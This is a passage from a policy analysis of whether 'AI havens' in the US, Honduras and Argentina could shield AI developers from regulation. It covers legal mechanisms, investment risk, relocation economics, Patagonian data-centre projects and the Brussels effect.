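An act of Congress is the most powerful route. Congress could exempt a city from environmental review, approve reactors there under simpler rules and prevent the surrounding state from applying its AI law there. It could also suspend copyright claims over training data, although owners might then demand compensation for the loss of their property. The act would have to name the laws, because a general promise of freedom would leave courts to guess which statutes Congress meant to remove.

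A president could not exempt a city from state or federal law just by leasing federal land to its developer. The federal government owns more than a quarter of the country's land, but state law applies on most of that land unless it conflicts with federal law. Federal statutes apply there too, and environmental review is often stricter because a federal agency has to approve the project.

Federal enclaves, often old military bases, are different because the state has handed its lawmaking power there to the national government. State laws from before the transfer generally still apply, but later ones don't unless Congress allows them. A federal court has treated the Presidio in San Francisco, where Lutter and Mason want a freedom city, as an enclave. An AI developer there could therefore argue that SB 53, which California passed more than a century after the transfer, doesn't govern its work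 inside the park.

The argument might fail for a company that also sold its models to the rest of California, since the state could say it was regulating those sales. Enclave status usually ends if the federal government sells the land, so a city in the Presidio would have to lease its plots to keep that status. Congress would first have to change the laws that protect the site as a park.

An interstate compact is a contract between states. Two neighbouring states could use one to set up a shared zone with its own building code, business law and AI rules. Such a compact needs Congress's consent if it increases the states' power at the expense of the national government. Without a federal waiver, it could displace only the members' own laws, so a compact between Wyoming and Montana would leave California's and New York's laws in force.

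One advantage of a compact is that a state can't rewrite it without the other members, whereas it can repeal an ordinary statute whenever it likes. But a state may still be able to leave the compact, depending on the wording. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the US Supreme Court let New Jersey leave a 1953 compact with New York on policing their shared port, because the text did not forbid withdrawal. States that wanted to reassure investors would have to write a fixed term into the agreement.

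### Why governments struggle to bind their successors

An act of Congress offers even less protection, because the next Congress can repeal it. Legislatures in most democracies work this way for good reason, since elections would no longer decide a question if one majority could settle it permanently. A government that wants to make a lasting promise usually has to put it in a contract.

American courts treat whether a state can break such a contract separately from whether it must pay for the breach. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), a company had paid the state for the right to run a lottery for 25 years, and the state then banned lotteries. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, holding that no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. AI safety rules would probably fall under the same power, so a state that had promised a developer "no AI rules until 2050"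 could still pass them.

*United States v. Winstar* (1996) gives investors stronger protection. During the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. Congress remained free to regulate, but the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages because it had in effect promised to bear the cost if the rules changed.

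A developer would therefore want a signed contract specifying who pays if the exemption ends. A foreign government can make a similar promise in a contract or investment treaty and let the investor enforce it through international arbitration instead of the country's own courts. Honduras has tested how much protection this gives.

### Honduras

Honduras first tried to create charter cities in 2011, when its Congress amended the constitution to allow them. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in October 2012. In December, Congress dismissed four of the judges who had voted against it. In January 2013 Congress approved a new constitutional amendment, and later that year it passed a law for Zones for Employment and Economic Development, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. The reconstituted court accepted the new version in 2014.

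The Honduran zones had far more power than an ordinary special economic zone. They could make their own civil and commercial rules, collect their own taxes and set up their own courts, under the supervision of a committee that the national government appointed. Honduras kept control of defence, foreign relations, elections and passports, and its criminal law still applied.

Próspera, on the island of Roatán, became the best known of them. An American company, Honduras Próspera Inc., obtained approval for the zone in 2017 and opened it in 2020. The company appoints four of the nine members of its council, and decisions need a two-thirds majority, so those four can block a measure by voting together. Residents sign an agreement with the zone. A business in a regulated industry must still follow rules, but it can choose those of one of several dozen approved countries or propose its own. It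 must also carry insurance.

The law also required a two-thirds majority in Congress to end the system, and even then existing zones would keep their rules for at least ten years. Próspera claims a 50-year guarantee, based partly on an investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait. Few governments have tried harder to reassure investors, since the guarantees rested on a constitutional amendment, a statute and several treaties.

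They did not prevent the repeal. Many Hondurans saw the zones as a surrender of sovereignty, and residents of Crawfish Rock, the village beside Próspera, feared losing their land. Xiomara Castro promised to abolish the zones and won the presidency in 2021. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law, which satisfied the two-thirds rule. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but did not hold the second vote that this change required in the next annual session.

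Próspera kept operating for two years with an unclear legal status. The constitution still allowed zones, but the law governing them had been repealed, and the company insisted on its ten-year transition period. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning. The ruling went further than the repeal because, at least under Honduran law, a guarantee that was never valid cannot give an investor ten more years.

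The company had already filed a claim against Honduras in December 2022 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, the World Bank's arbitration body, under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It asked for up to $10.775 billion, about two-thirds of the Honduran government's annual budget at the time. Próspera had attracted investment in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at most, so most of the claim is for profits it expected to make later.

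Honduras withdrew from the arbitration centre in 2024, but that did not end the case, which had already begun. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected the government's argument that the company should first have gone to the Honduran courts. By the end of that year the tribunal had not ruled on the main claim, and Próspera was still operating. Nasry Asfura, whose National Party created the zones, became president in January 2026. He could try to settle the case, but he can't overturn the Supreme Court's ruling by decree, so the zone would probably need a new constitutional basis to be secure.

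Opponents of havens can point out that even a constitutional amendment lasted less than a decade before a new majority turned against it. Supporters can answer that Honduras may still have to pay a very large sum, and that other governments will notice. Both are right, but the second point is little comfort to a company that wanted to run a business rather than sue a government. The way Honduras adopted the zones also contributed to their failure, because Congress had removed the judges who stood in the way and opponents never accepted the result as legitimate. If a large part of the country considers a promise improper, the next candidate has a reason to campaign against it.

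### Argentina's stability clause

The proposed 30-year stability clause in the Súper RIGI is a promise that later laws will not worsen an investor's terms. It treats the incentives as a vested right, so an approved project would own its benefits much as it owns its land. Argentina's constitution requires compensation when the state expropriates property. A later Congress could close the scheme to newcomers, but if it took the 15% tax rate away from an existing data centre, the owner could claim that the state had expropriated its property.

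That is much stronger protection than a speech, but it covers incentives on tax, customs and currency, whereas an AI haven needs to promise exemption from AI rules. If Congress passed a law in 2030 requiring every developer to have its models audited, the data centre would still pay tax at 15%, and its owner would find it hard to argue that the audit had taken away a tax incentive.

Argentina could extend the clause to AI rules, but that could prove expensive. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company claimed compensation after California banned a petrol additive. The arbitrators rejected the claim, holding that a fair, non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose is not normally expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to make one. A clause that named AI regulation would be such a promise. If Argentina later found that a model on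 its territory was dangerous and ordered the developer to make it safer, it might have to compensate the developer. To avoid this, Argentina would need an exception for serious danger, and investors would worry about how later governments might use it.

Investors also have reason to doubt the tax promise. Argentina's 1993 mining law guaranteed 30 years of fiscal stability too, yet in 2007 the government began charging export duties to mines that held the guarantee. After the 2001 financial crisis, the country broke its promises to foreign utility companies about the prices they could charge, and it became the most frequent defendant at the World Bank's arbitration centre. Some companies won their cases but waited years for payment.

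The next presidential election is in October 2027, and investors worry about what a new government would do. When Milei's party lost a provincial election in Buenos Aires in September 2025, the main Argentine share index fell by about 13% the next trading day, which showed how much investors think depends on him. A data centre approved in 2027 would barely be under construction when voters chose the government that had to honour its terms, and seven more presidential elections would follow before the 30 years were over.

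Milei could reduce the worry by winning his opponents' support for the scheme. The concessions on local suppliers that held up the bill this autumn may help, because they give Argentine companies and provincial politicians a reason to defend the scheme later. He has made no comparable effort to win opponents over to the promise not to regulate AI.

### What a revocable exemption is worth

Suppose an exemption saves a data centre $10 million a year for 30 years, roughly what the lower income-tax rate would save on an annual profit of $100 million. If the exemption were certain to last, the savings would be worth about $94 million today to an investor who discounts future money by 10% a year.

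Now suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the government revokes the exemption for good. The investor has a 90% chance of receiving the first year's saving, an 81% chance of receiving the second year's, and so on. The exemption is now worth about $45 million, less than half as much. The table shows how the value changes with the risk and the length of the project.

| Chance of revocation each year | Value over 3 years | Value over 30 years | Chance that it lasts 30 years |
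|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $24.9 million | $94.3 million | 100% |
| 5% | $22.5 million | $62.6 million | 21% |
| 10% | $20.4 million | $44.9 million | 4% |
| 20% | $16.4 million | $26.7 million | 0.1% |

A 10% yearly risk that the government will withdraw the exemption lowers its expected value by 18% for a three-year project and by 52% for a 30-year project. The longer project loses more because most of its savings come after the government has had several chances to withdraw the exemption.

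If the investor expected to recover half of the missing savings as compensation through arbitration, the exemption would be worth about $70 million instead of $45 million, before legal costs. A stability clause can therefore make an exemption worth more to the investor even if it can't prevent a repeal, but only if the investor believes that the government will pay.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but it may rise once the investor has built something. The company can then no longer move its buildings or its grid connection, so the government can demand more from it than when it could still go elsewhere. The political economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain", after watching governments renegotiate with foreign mining and oil companies. An investor who expects such demands will ask at the start for a larger saving, insist on getting the benefits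 early, or build less.

The owner of a data centre risks the most if the city or state breaks its promise. A developer that rents the machines for a training run of a few months needs the exemption only for that time, and can take the finished model elsewhere if the government changes.

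## Whether frontier developers would come

A developer that rents machines for a few months could use a haven without moving staff there. Different things draw a developer's legal seat, researchers, compute and customers to a place. Only the compute seems likely to go to a place like Patagonia, and developers choose compute sites mainly by the price of electricity and how soon they can get it.

### The legal seat and the researchers

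A developer's legal seat is the easiest part of its business to move. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, Tesla moved its legal seat from Delaware to Texas in June 2024 without moving its factories. But a new seat wouldn't exempt a developer from the EU's AI Act, which covers any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever the company is registered. Tax isn't an obvious reason to move either. Outside its incentive schemes, Argentina taxes company profits at up to 35%, compared with a US federal rate of 21%.

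Frontier developers also have unusual ownership arrangements that depend on American law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Its prospectus describes a single share, controlled by its seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. If Anthropic reincorporated abroad, its lawyers would have to recreate these arrangements under another legal system. Argentina's company-law bill would make that easier by letting companies choose foreign law for their internal disputes, but a company can already use Delaware law by incorporating in Delaware.

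Researchers are much harder to move. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in San Francisco in autumn 2026, months after SB 53 took effect. One reason is that AI staff change jobs often. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a survey in which a third of AI workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the past year. Staff who moved from San Francisco to Trelew might have no other AI employer nearby. California also refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses, which elsewhere stop staff from joining a rival. This restriction on employers probably helped to build the San Francisco cluster.

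According to Abiri, 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates, and many of them now work in the United States. They moved to places that already had employers, so a haven with no developers would have to attract a whole community at once. Singapore is trying to do this with public money and training.

British founders look abroad for similar reasons. In a survey by Tech Nation, a network for start-ups, 43% said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country, although Britain had no frontier AI law for them to escape. Tech Nation told Parliament of an exodus to the United States and pointed to shortages of skilled staff and of capital for growing companies.

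California's record doesn't prove that developers would tolerate every rule. SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. A law that delayed releases for months would be a harder test.

### The compute and the customers

Developers already put their compute far from their researchers. OpenAI's flagship computing campus is in Texas, and xAI built its Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, while its researchers worked in California. Both places could quickly provide land and a great deal of power.

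The absence of frontier AI rules can matter little to where developers build, as a paused project in Britain shows. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project in north-east England that would start with 8,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, and could grow to 31,000. It paused the project in April 2026, blaming industrial electricity prices and the rules on AI and copyright, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Britain had taken a light-touch approach and, unlike the EU, had not regulated the development of frontier models (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), but this did not make its electricity cheaper or settle its copyright law.

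OpenAI's explanation may be incomplete. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the company was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties were behind the decision. A company that wants both to save money and to loosen copyright law has a reason to blame copyright. In the same statement, OpenAI called London the home of its largest international research hub, according to Technology Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses UK Data Centre Due to Energy and Policy Issues*, so it was keeping its researchers in the UK even though it had paused building compute there.

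A data centre that draws 500 megawatts all year uses 4.38 billion kilowatt-hours, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes its annual electricity bill by about $44 million. Delay costs even more. If a company has spent $25 billion on a site and could earn 10% a year on that money elsewhere, each month spent waiting for a grid connection costs it about $208 million. A government that can connect a data centre quickly therefore offers developers something very valuable, whatever its AI laws.

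Developers told the Financial Times that Patagonia suited training, which needs a lot of power and can happen far from users, according to *Milei quiere atraer centros de datos a la estepa patagónica*, Búsqueda's Spanish version of the article. But applications that must respond quickly need data centres near their users.

Customers won't move. Argentina has about 46 million people, far fewer than the EU, so no developer would give up Europe to sell there. A developer that kept its European customers but ignored the AI Act would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum would be $1.05 billion for a developer with annual sales of $35 billion.

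### When a move pays

The decision comes down to an inequality. A move pays if

C + T > M + O + L

C is the compliance cost the developer avoids, and T is the value of the time it gains. M is the cost of moving, O is the extra cost of operating in the new place, and L is the expected loss of markets (the chance of losing them multiplied by the profit they bring).

Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and sales of $35 billion over the previous 12 months.

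Official estimates of compliance costs are much smaller, though none fits a frontier developer well. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of setting up a quality management system at up to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Those figures were for makers of high-risk systems. EU legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. The example therefore uses a yearly cost of $50 million, more than a hundred times the Commission's highest figure.

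Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size moved its research to Argentina. The table uses Anthropic's headcount and sales, and everything else in it is an assumption.

| Term | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| C, compliance avoided | 100 compliance staff at $500,000 each, all unnecessary after the move | $50 million |
| T, time gained | Two releases a year, each a week earlier; a new model raises weekly sales by 20%; half the extra sales are profit | $135 million |
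| M, moving | 1,500 of 5,300 staff move, at $200,000 each, spread over five years | $60 million |
| O, extra operating cost | Those 1,500 people want $200,000 a year more to live there | $300 million |
| L, expected loss of markets | The EU brings in 20% of sales, half of it profit; 2% chance a year of losing it | $70 million |

The developer would gain $185 million a year and lose $430 million, so it would stay. Compliance costs barely affect the result. They come to $50 million, which is 0.4% of what Anthropic spent in 2025, and the company has grown a lot since then.

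Whether the move would pay depends most on two assumptions. It would pay if the researchers would move for no extra pay, since the cost would fall to $130 million. It would also pay if the rules delayed each release by three weeks instead of one, since the time gained would be worth about $404 million. A haven is therefore worth much more to developers as protection against strict future rules than as a way to avoid present ones.

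Abiri reports a longer delay in China, where Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. On the example's assumptions, a delay of that length would cost a company of Anthropic's size $1.75 billion. Baidu stayed in China anyway, because its customers and staff were there and leaving would not have exempted it from the rules for selling to the Chinese public.

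The example favors the haven because it assumes that the developer escapes all its compliance work with only a 2% chance each year of losing its European sales. In practice, the EU's duties apply to developers that sell there, so a developer that kept selling there would avoid very little of that work. If openly ignoring the rules brought a 50% chance of losing the EU market, L would rise to $1.75 billion.

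### What strict rules did to factories

Economists have studied for decades whether environmental rules drive factories abroad. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed that research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), which Abiri cites. They found that strict rules can have small negative effects on trade, jobs and the location of plants in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs and nearness to customers, skilled workers and related companies mattered much more.

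Their own work on energy prices indicates the size of the effect. Using data on 42 countries and 62 manufacturing sectors from 1996 to 2011, they estimated that imports rise by only 0.2% when the energy price gap between two countries' sectors grows by 10%. The estimate covers short-run changes in trade, so it could miss a company that builds its next plant abroad ten years later.

Rema Hanna tested that possibility more directly in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010). Under the US Clean Air Act, counties that miss air-quality standards must impose stricter rules on polluting plants. Hanna followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared them by how heavily the rules affected their plants. The rules led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Those increases are large enough to worry a legislator, but the heavily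 regulated companies did not shift their investment disproportionately to developing countries, which is what an Argentine haven would need.

Companies may also move within a country more readily than they leave it. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties under stricter air pollution rules with other counties between 1972 and 1987. The regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, and the comparison counts each of these twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. Still, a Californian developer that wanted to escape state rules would more naturally move to Texas than to Patagonia.

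AI developers may respond more strongly to regulation than factories do in some ways. A steelmaker that moves abroad has to ship its steel back, while a developer can send a finished model over the internet. A developer can also rent compute instead of building its own, which makes leaving cheaper. Because developers release new models every few months, they could lose their lead through a delay that a cement company would hardly notice.

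The main reason to expect a weaker response is that developers would gain little by moving production, since the EU's AI rules apply to the companies that sell models there. Many environmental rules instead apply to how a factory makes its product, so a steelmaker can escape them by producing abroad and importing the steel. Frontier developers also spend a tiny share of their budgets on compliance, while the industries that moved because of environmental rules had large costs to avoid.

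Data centres and research may respond quite differently to a haven. Data centres, like aluminium smelters, are built where power is cheap, while the people who design the models depend on a cluster of skilled workers and investors.

Copyright is the best candidate for an exception, because liability often depends on where training takes place. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that an image model Stability AI had trained abroad was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. If that reasoning stands, a developer could train a model abroad and then sell it in Britain, but only if the country where it trained the model had a clear legal exception for training.

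### Threats to leave and products held back

Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. It later opened offices in several European cities, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, so the warning was never tested. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and the following month it committed to stay as part of an agreement with the state's attorney general.

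These cases suggest that threats to leave are easy to make, but they don't show that the threats were empty. Legislators softened or dropped some of the rules that developers complained about, which may be part of why the companies stayed.

Developers more often respond to strict rules by holding back a product than by moving. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute with regulators was over privacy law and the use of people's posts for training. It kept its European headquarters in Dublin. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU or Britain until about two months later.

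In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

A haven can't help much in cases like these. If Meta had moved every researcher to Buenos Aires, it would still have had to decide whether to offer its models in Germany. Europeans are worse off when they get products late or not at all, and supporters of lighter rules can fairly cite this as a reason to change European law. But it doesn't give us reason to expect developers to move to Argentina.

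Lighter rules alone might not bring more developers to Europe either. Abiri, who opposes deregulation, draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford to argue that Europe lags mainly for other reasons. Its capital markets are shallow and divided by country, its bankruptcy rules punish failure, and its immigration and labour laws make it hard to bring in and reorganise staff. Argentina would have to solve several of the same problems.

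### What Argentina has attracted

The Associated Press obtained official Argentine logs of meetings between President Milei or his aides and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to its story in La Nación. Crusoe, which helped build OpenAI's campus in Texas, sought talks with Argentine energy officials. Meetings take a large company very little effort, however, and none of the four has announced that it will build its own data centre in Argentina.

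The most prominent project began with a letter of intent. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy, a new Argentine company, announced Stargate Argentina, a data centre of up to 500 megawatts that could cost $25 billion. Seven months later, the economy ministry confirmed that no resolution had put the letter into effect, according to Perfil's *Sin rastros de Stargate* (2026). Stargate was not among the 17 projects approved under the existing incentive scheme or the 23 under review.

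Infobae's *Clima de Negocios* (2026) reported that in June two executives connected with the project insisted it had not been abandoned. In August, Sur Energy said the next step was up to OpenAI. OpenAI then told the Financial Times that it was only "a possible customer" and that any purchase would depend on Sur Energy developing the data centre. Each company was apparently waiting for the other. A letter of intent rarely obliges anyone to build, and Sur Energy would struggle to borrow $25 billion without a customer committed to paying.

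The table shows the main projects as of November 2026. It draws on La Opinión's *La Argentina en la carrera global por los centros de datos*, Búsqueda and the Associated Press story in La Nación.

| Company | Plan | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sur Energy | Up to 500 MW and $25 billion | Letter of intent with OpenAI; no construction |
| Green Capital | 300 MW at first, for $3 billion; up to 3,000 MW later | Land leased; no customer; construction from about 2028 |
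| Pampa Energía | Power for a centre of up to 500 MW | Looking for developers |
| FlexDomes | 120 MW, starting with $1.4 billion | Under study |
| Unblock Energy | Several hundred MW | A 12 MW site in operation |

Green Capital has done more than most. It has leased 130,000 hectares in Chubut from 14 landowners and plans to generate all its own electricity. Its representative said that Patagonia beat every other location the company had compared. But Green Capital wants to lease the data centre to large technology companies, and none had signed. The plan would cost about $10 million per megawatt, a fifth of the figure for Stargate Argentina. Most of the difference is presumably the cost of chips, which a tenant would have to buy, so the tenant would risk more money in Patagonia than Green Capital would.

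Investors seem to want to test Argentina before they commit. Pampa's potential customers are asking for pilot sites of 20 to 40 megawatts, according to Cyprus Mail's *Tech explores Argentina's Patagonia for mega data centers* (2026), and the electrical equipment for the full 500 megawatts would cost almost $900 million.

Argentina is also behind its neighbours in data centres, with less than 40 megawatts of capacity compared with 400 in Chile. Amazon is going ahead with a large centre in Chile, and Google is building one in Uruguay. These countries did not attract data centres through a promise like Milei's. Chile's government proposed a risk-based AI law in 2024, and Brazil's Senate passed one that December, yet both remained more established markets for data centres than Argentina.

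Years of economic instability and too little investment in the grid explain much of the gap. Hadassa Lutz, who advises data-centre companies, told Reuters that "saying you have power is not enough". Patagonia has gas and wind but lacks transmission lines and enough separate fibre-optic routes, so one broken cable could cut off a site. The government plans a second landing station for undersea cables.

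Milei's supporters can point out that he took office only in December 2023 and that data centres take years to plan. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, when Democrats won and voters in several places approved limits on data centres, Unblock's founder reported a flood of calls from American investors and possible customers. He has an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that the election results prompted the calls. If the calls lead to contracts, they will be evidence of regulatory flight, but the companies would be fleeing local limits on land, water and power. Argentina could welcome them and still regulate AI models as strictly as it liked.

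### Why missing law can keep investors away

A senior Argentine official, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that companies are waiting for the country to settle its rules on training AI with copyrighted works and on sending personal data abroad. The official's government promises not to regulate AI.

Copyright is the clearest example of how a country that leaves AI unregulated can be riskier for a developer than Singapore or the United States. Argentina has no AI act, but its 1933 copyright law has only narrow exceptions, none written for AI training. A developer that copied millions of books onto servers in Patagonia could be breaking that law. Singapore has a statute that would protect the developer if it had lawful access to the books. In the United States, the developer could rely on fair use, a flexible exception that some judges have already applied to training.

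Argentine law also restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately, which makes it difficult to run a data centre that constantly sends data to foreign companies. Repealing the law would not solve the problem, because the EU allows personal data to flow freely to Argentina on the basis that Argentine privacy law is adequate. Without that law, Argentina could lose the EU's approval, and European customers would find it harder to use a data centre in Patagonia.

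An investor who doesn't know what the law will be can often do better by waiting, even when investing now would be profitable on average. Suppose a project would make $400 million if Argentina adopts a favourable copyright rule and lose $200 million if it adopts an unfavourable one, with equal chances. Investing now is worth $100 million on average. If the investor waits a year to learn the rule and builds only if it is favourable, the project is worth about $182 million on average, with the delayed profit discounted at 10%.

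Suppose that Congress passes a stricter rule today, which costs the project some money but guarantees a profit of $150 million. Waiting would only delay that profit, so the investor builds at once. In this example, the investor builds sooner with a clear and fairly demanding law than without one. The risk that a later government will revoke an exemption also delays investment, and some investors are already waiting for the election of October 2027.

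La Opinión notes that Argentina also has no specific commercial, tax or environmental rules for data centres. In September 2026 the government announced that large new projects in any industry must provide the infrastructure for 80% of their own electricity needs. The rule makes sense for a weak grid, but a company that had budgeted in August to rely on the public network would have had to redo its budget.

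The appeal of regulation is easy to overstate. In 2025, responding to a British government consultation on copyright, OpenAI said that companies choose where to train models according to "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". OpenAI wanted clear permission to train. A clear prohibition would also have ended the uncertainty, but it would have sent the company elsewhere. Abiri observes that "regulatory clarity" is often a euphemism for minimal oversight.

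Abiri's evidence that good rules attract investment is also weaker than it looks. Companies that completed tests in Britain's financial sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose the participants, and it may have picked companies that investors would have backed anyway.

Developers therefore seem to want law that is permissive and settled. To provide it, Argentina's Congress would have to write a copyright exception for training, define its conditions, and keep privacy protections that satisfy Europe. Those would be rules about AI, which Milei has promised not to make.

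## Whether a haven weakens rules elsewhere or can be contained

A haven can change the rules elsewhere even if no developer moves to it, because legislators act on what they expect companies to do. Abiri recounts that in March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with little oversight. Such a warning is more credible when a president is inviting companies to relocate to his country.

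### Two predictions

One prediction is a race to the bottom. A government that fears losing its developers loosens its rules, its neighbours do the same, and all of them end up with weaker rules than any would have chosen alone. This requires that companies can leave, or at least that legislators believe they can.

The opposite prediction is the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's name for the way EU rules spread abroad. A company in a haven still has to follow the law in its customers' countries, and if making one product is cheaper than making two, it sells the compliant one everywhere.

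Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this idea to the draft AI Act. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change what they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act. The de facto effect depends on five conditions:

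- the market is large and multinational companies serve it;
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- its regulators can write and enforce workable rules;
- customers keep buying when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality;
- separate versions for different markets are expensive.

The last condition matters most for frontier AI. Suppose a developer loses $20 million a year in sales outside Europe by selling its EU version worldwide. If a second version requires training another model for $200 million, the developer will sell one version. If the second version is the same model without a safety report, it costs almost nothing, and customers outside Europe don't get the report.

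Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest de facto effect in "high-risk" products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. The draft set no special duties for general-purpose models, but they thought developers might adapt those models too, so that products built on them would comply by default. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the same year, predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

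### How far Europe's rules have spread

Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singled out Peru, which has two AI laws that follow the EU model, and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) likened the Act's influence to that of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, but also cited critics who think European rules are a poor fit for poorer countries.

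*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in the laws, guidance and strategies of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions on at least three of these subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU required model developers to have their models evaluated.

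These findings count against a strong de jure effect. They also make Argentina's offer less distinctive, since most of these countries already impose no such duties on developers, even though they don't advertise it.

There is less evidence on companies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the AI Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are a poor place to look for the Act's effects, because its duties for the most capable models concern testing, security and incident reports.

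Christoph (2026) writes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that a developer's compliance staff can prepare a safety report for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere can also use. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, he doubts that the EU's rules will spread automatically because the AI Act differs from the GDPR. Companies rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the GDPR and had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries, but under the AI Act they can keep the same model everywhere and vary the paperwork.

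Schwab and colleagues also report a reply by another researcher, Iradukunda, who argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice will follow it worldwide. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so in this view customising models for each market would be expensive. The argument is convincing for changes made in training, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, but less so for filters around the model, which a developer can switch off for customers outside Europe.

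*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) makes the more modest claim that the AI Act is one approach among several and that governments learn from one another. That fits the American states better than either prediction. California wrote its own definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", which have no direct counterpart in the EU's law. New York then borrowed from California, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress uses California's computing threshold. Siegmann and Anderljung had mentioned that such a "California effect" was possible.

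### Why governments loosened their rules

California is the best test of the race to the bottom, because it has the most developers to lose. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to undergo outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. A violation that caused harm could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest models covered.

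Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered OpenAI's warning about people leaving the state by saying that the bill also covered companies with headquarters elsewhere. Newsom's veto message objected instead that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, so it could miss smaller dangerous ones, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. But he clearly had the industry in mind too, since he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

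A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement and capped penalties at $1 million. This gives some support to both predictions. The threat of losing companies may have helped defeat the stricter bill, but California still went from having no frontier AI law to having one, which a race to the bottom would not produce.

New York followed the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The changes spared developers from following two quite different laws, a separate motive from keeping them in the state. Illinois then added SB 315. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered outside these two states, so their threats to leave have little force there. A state with many customers and few developers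 can therefore regulate more freely than California can.

The EU's postponement of high-risk duties is often cited as proof that strict rules can't survive competition. Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* notes that it took effect six days before the duties were due to apply. Its supporters had several motives, and the fear that frontier developers would leave was not prominent among them:

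- A new European Commission had promised competitiveness and simpler rules, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*, and some leaders feared falling behind a deregulating United States.
- Europe built few large models. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* counts three in a year, compared with 40 in the United States and 15 in China.
- The technical standards that companies needed were late, and World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that governments had not designated most of the bodies that would check compliance.

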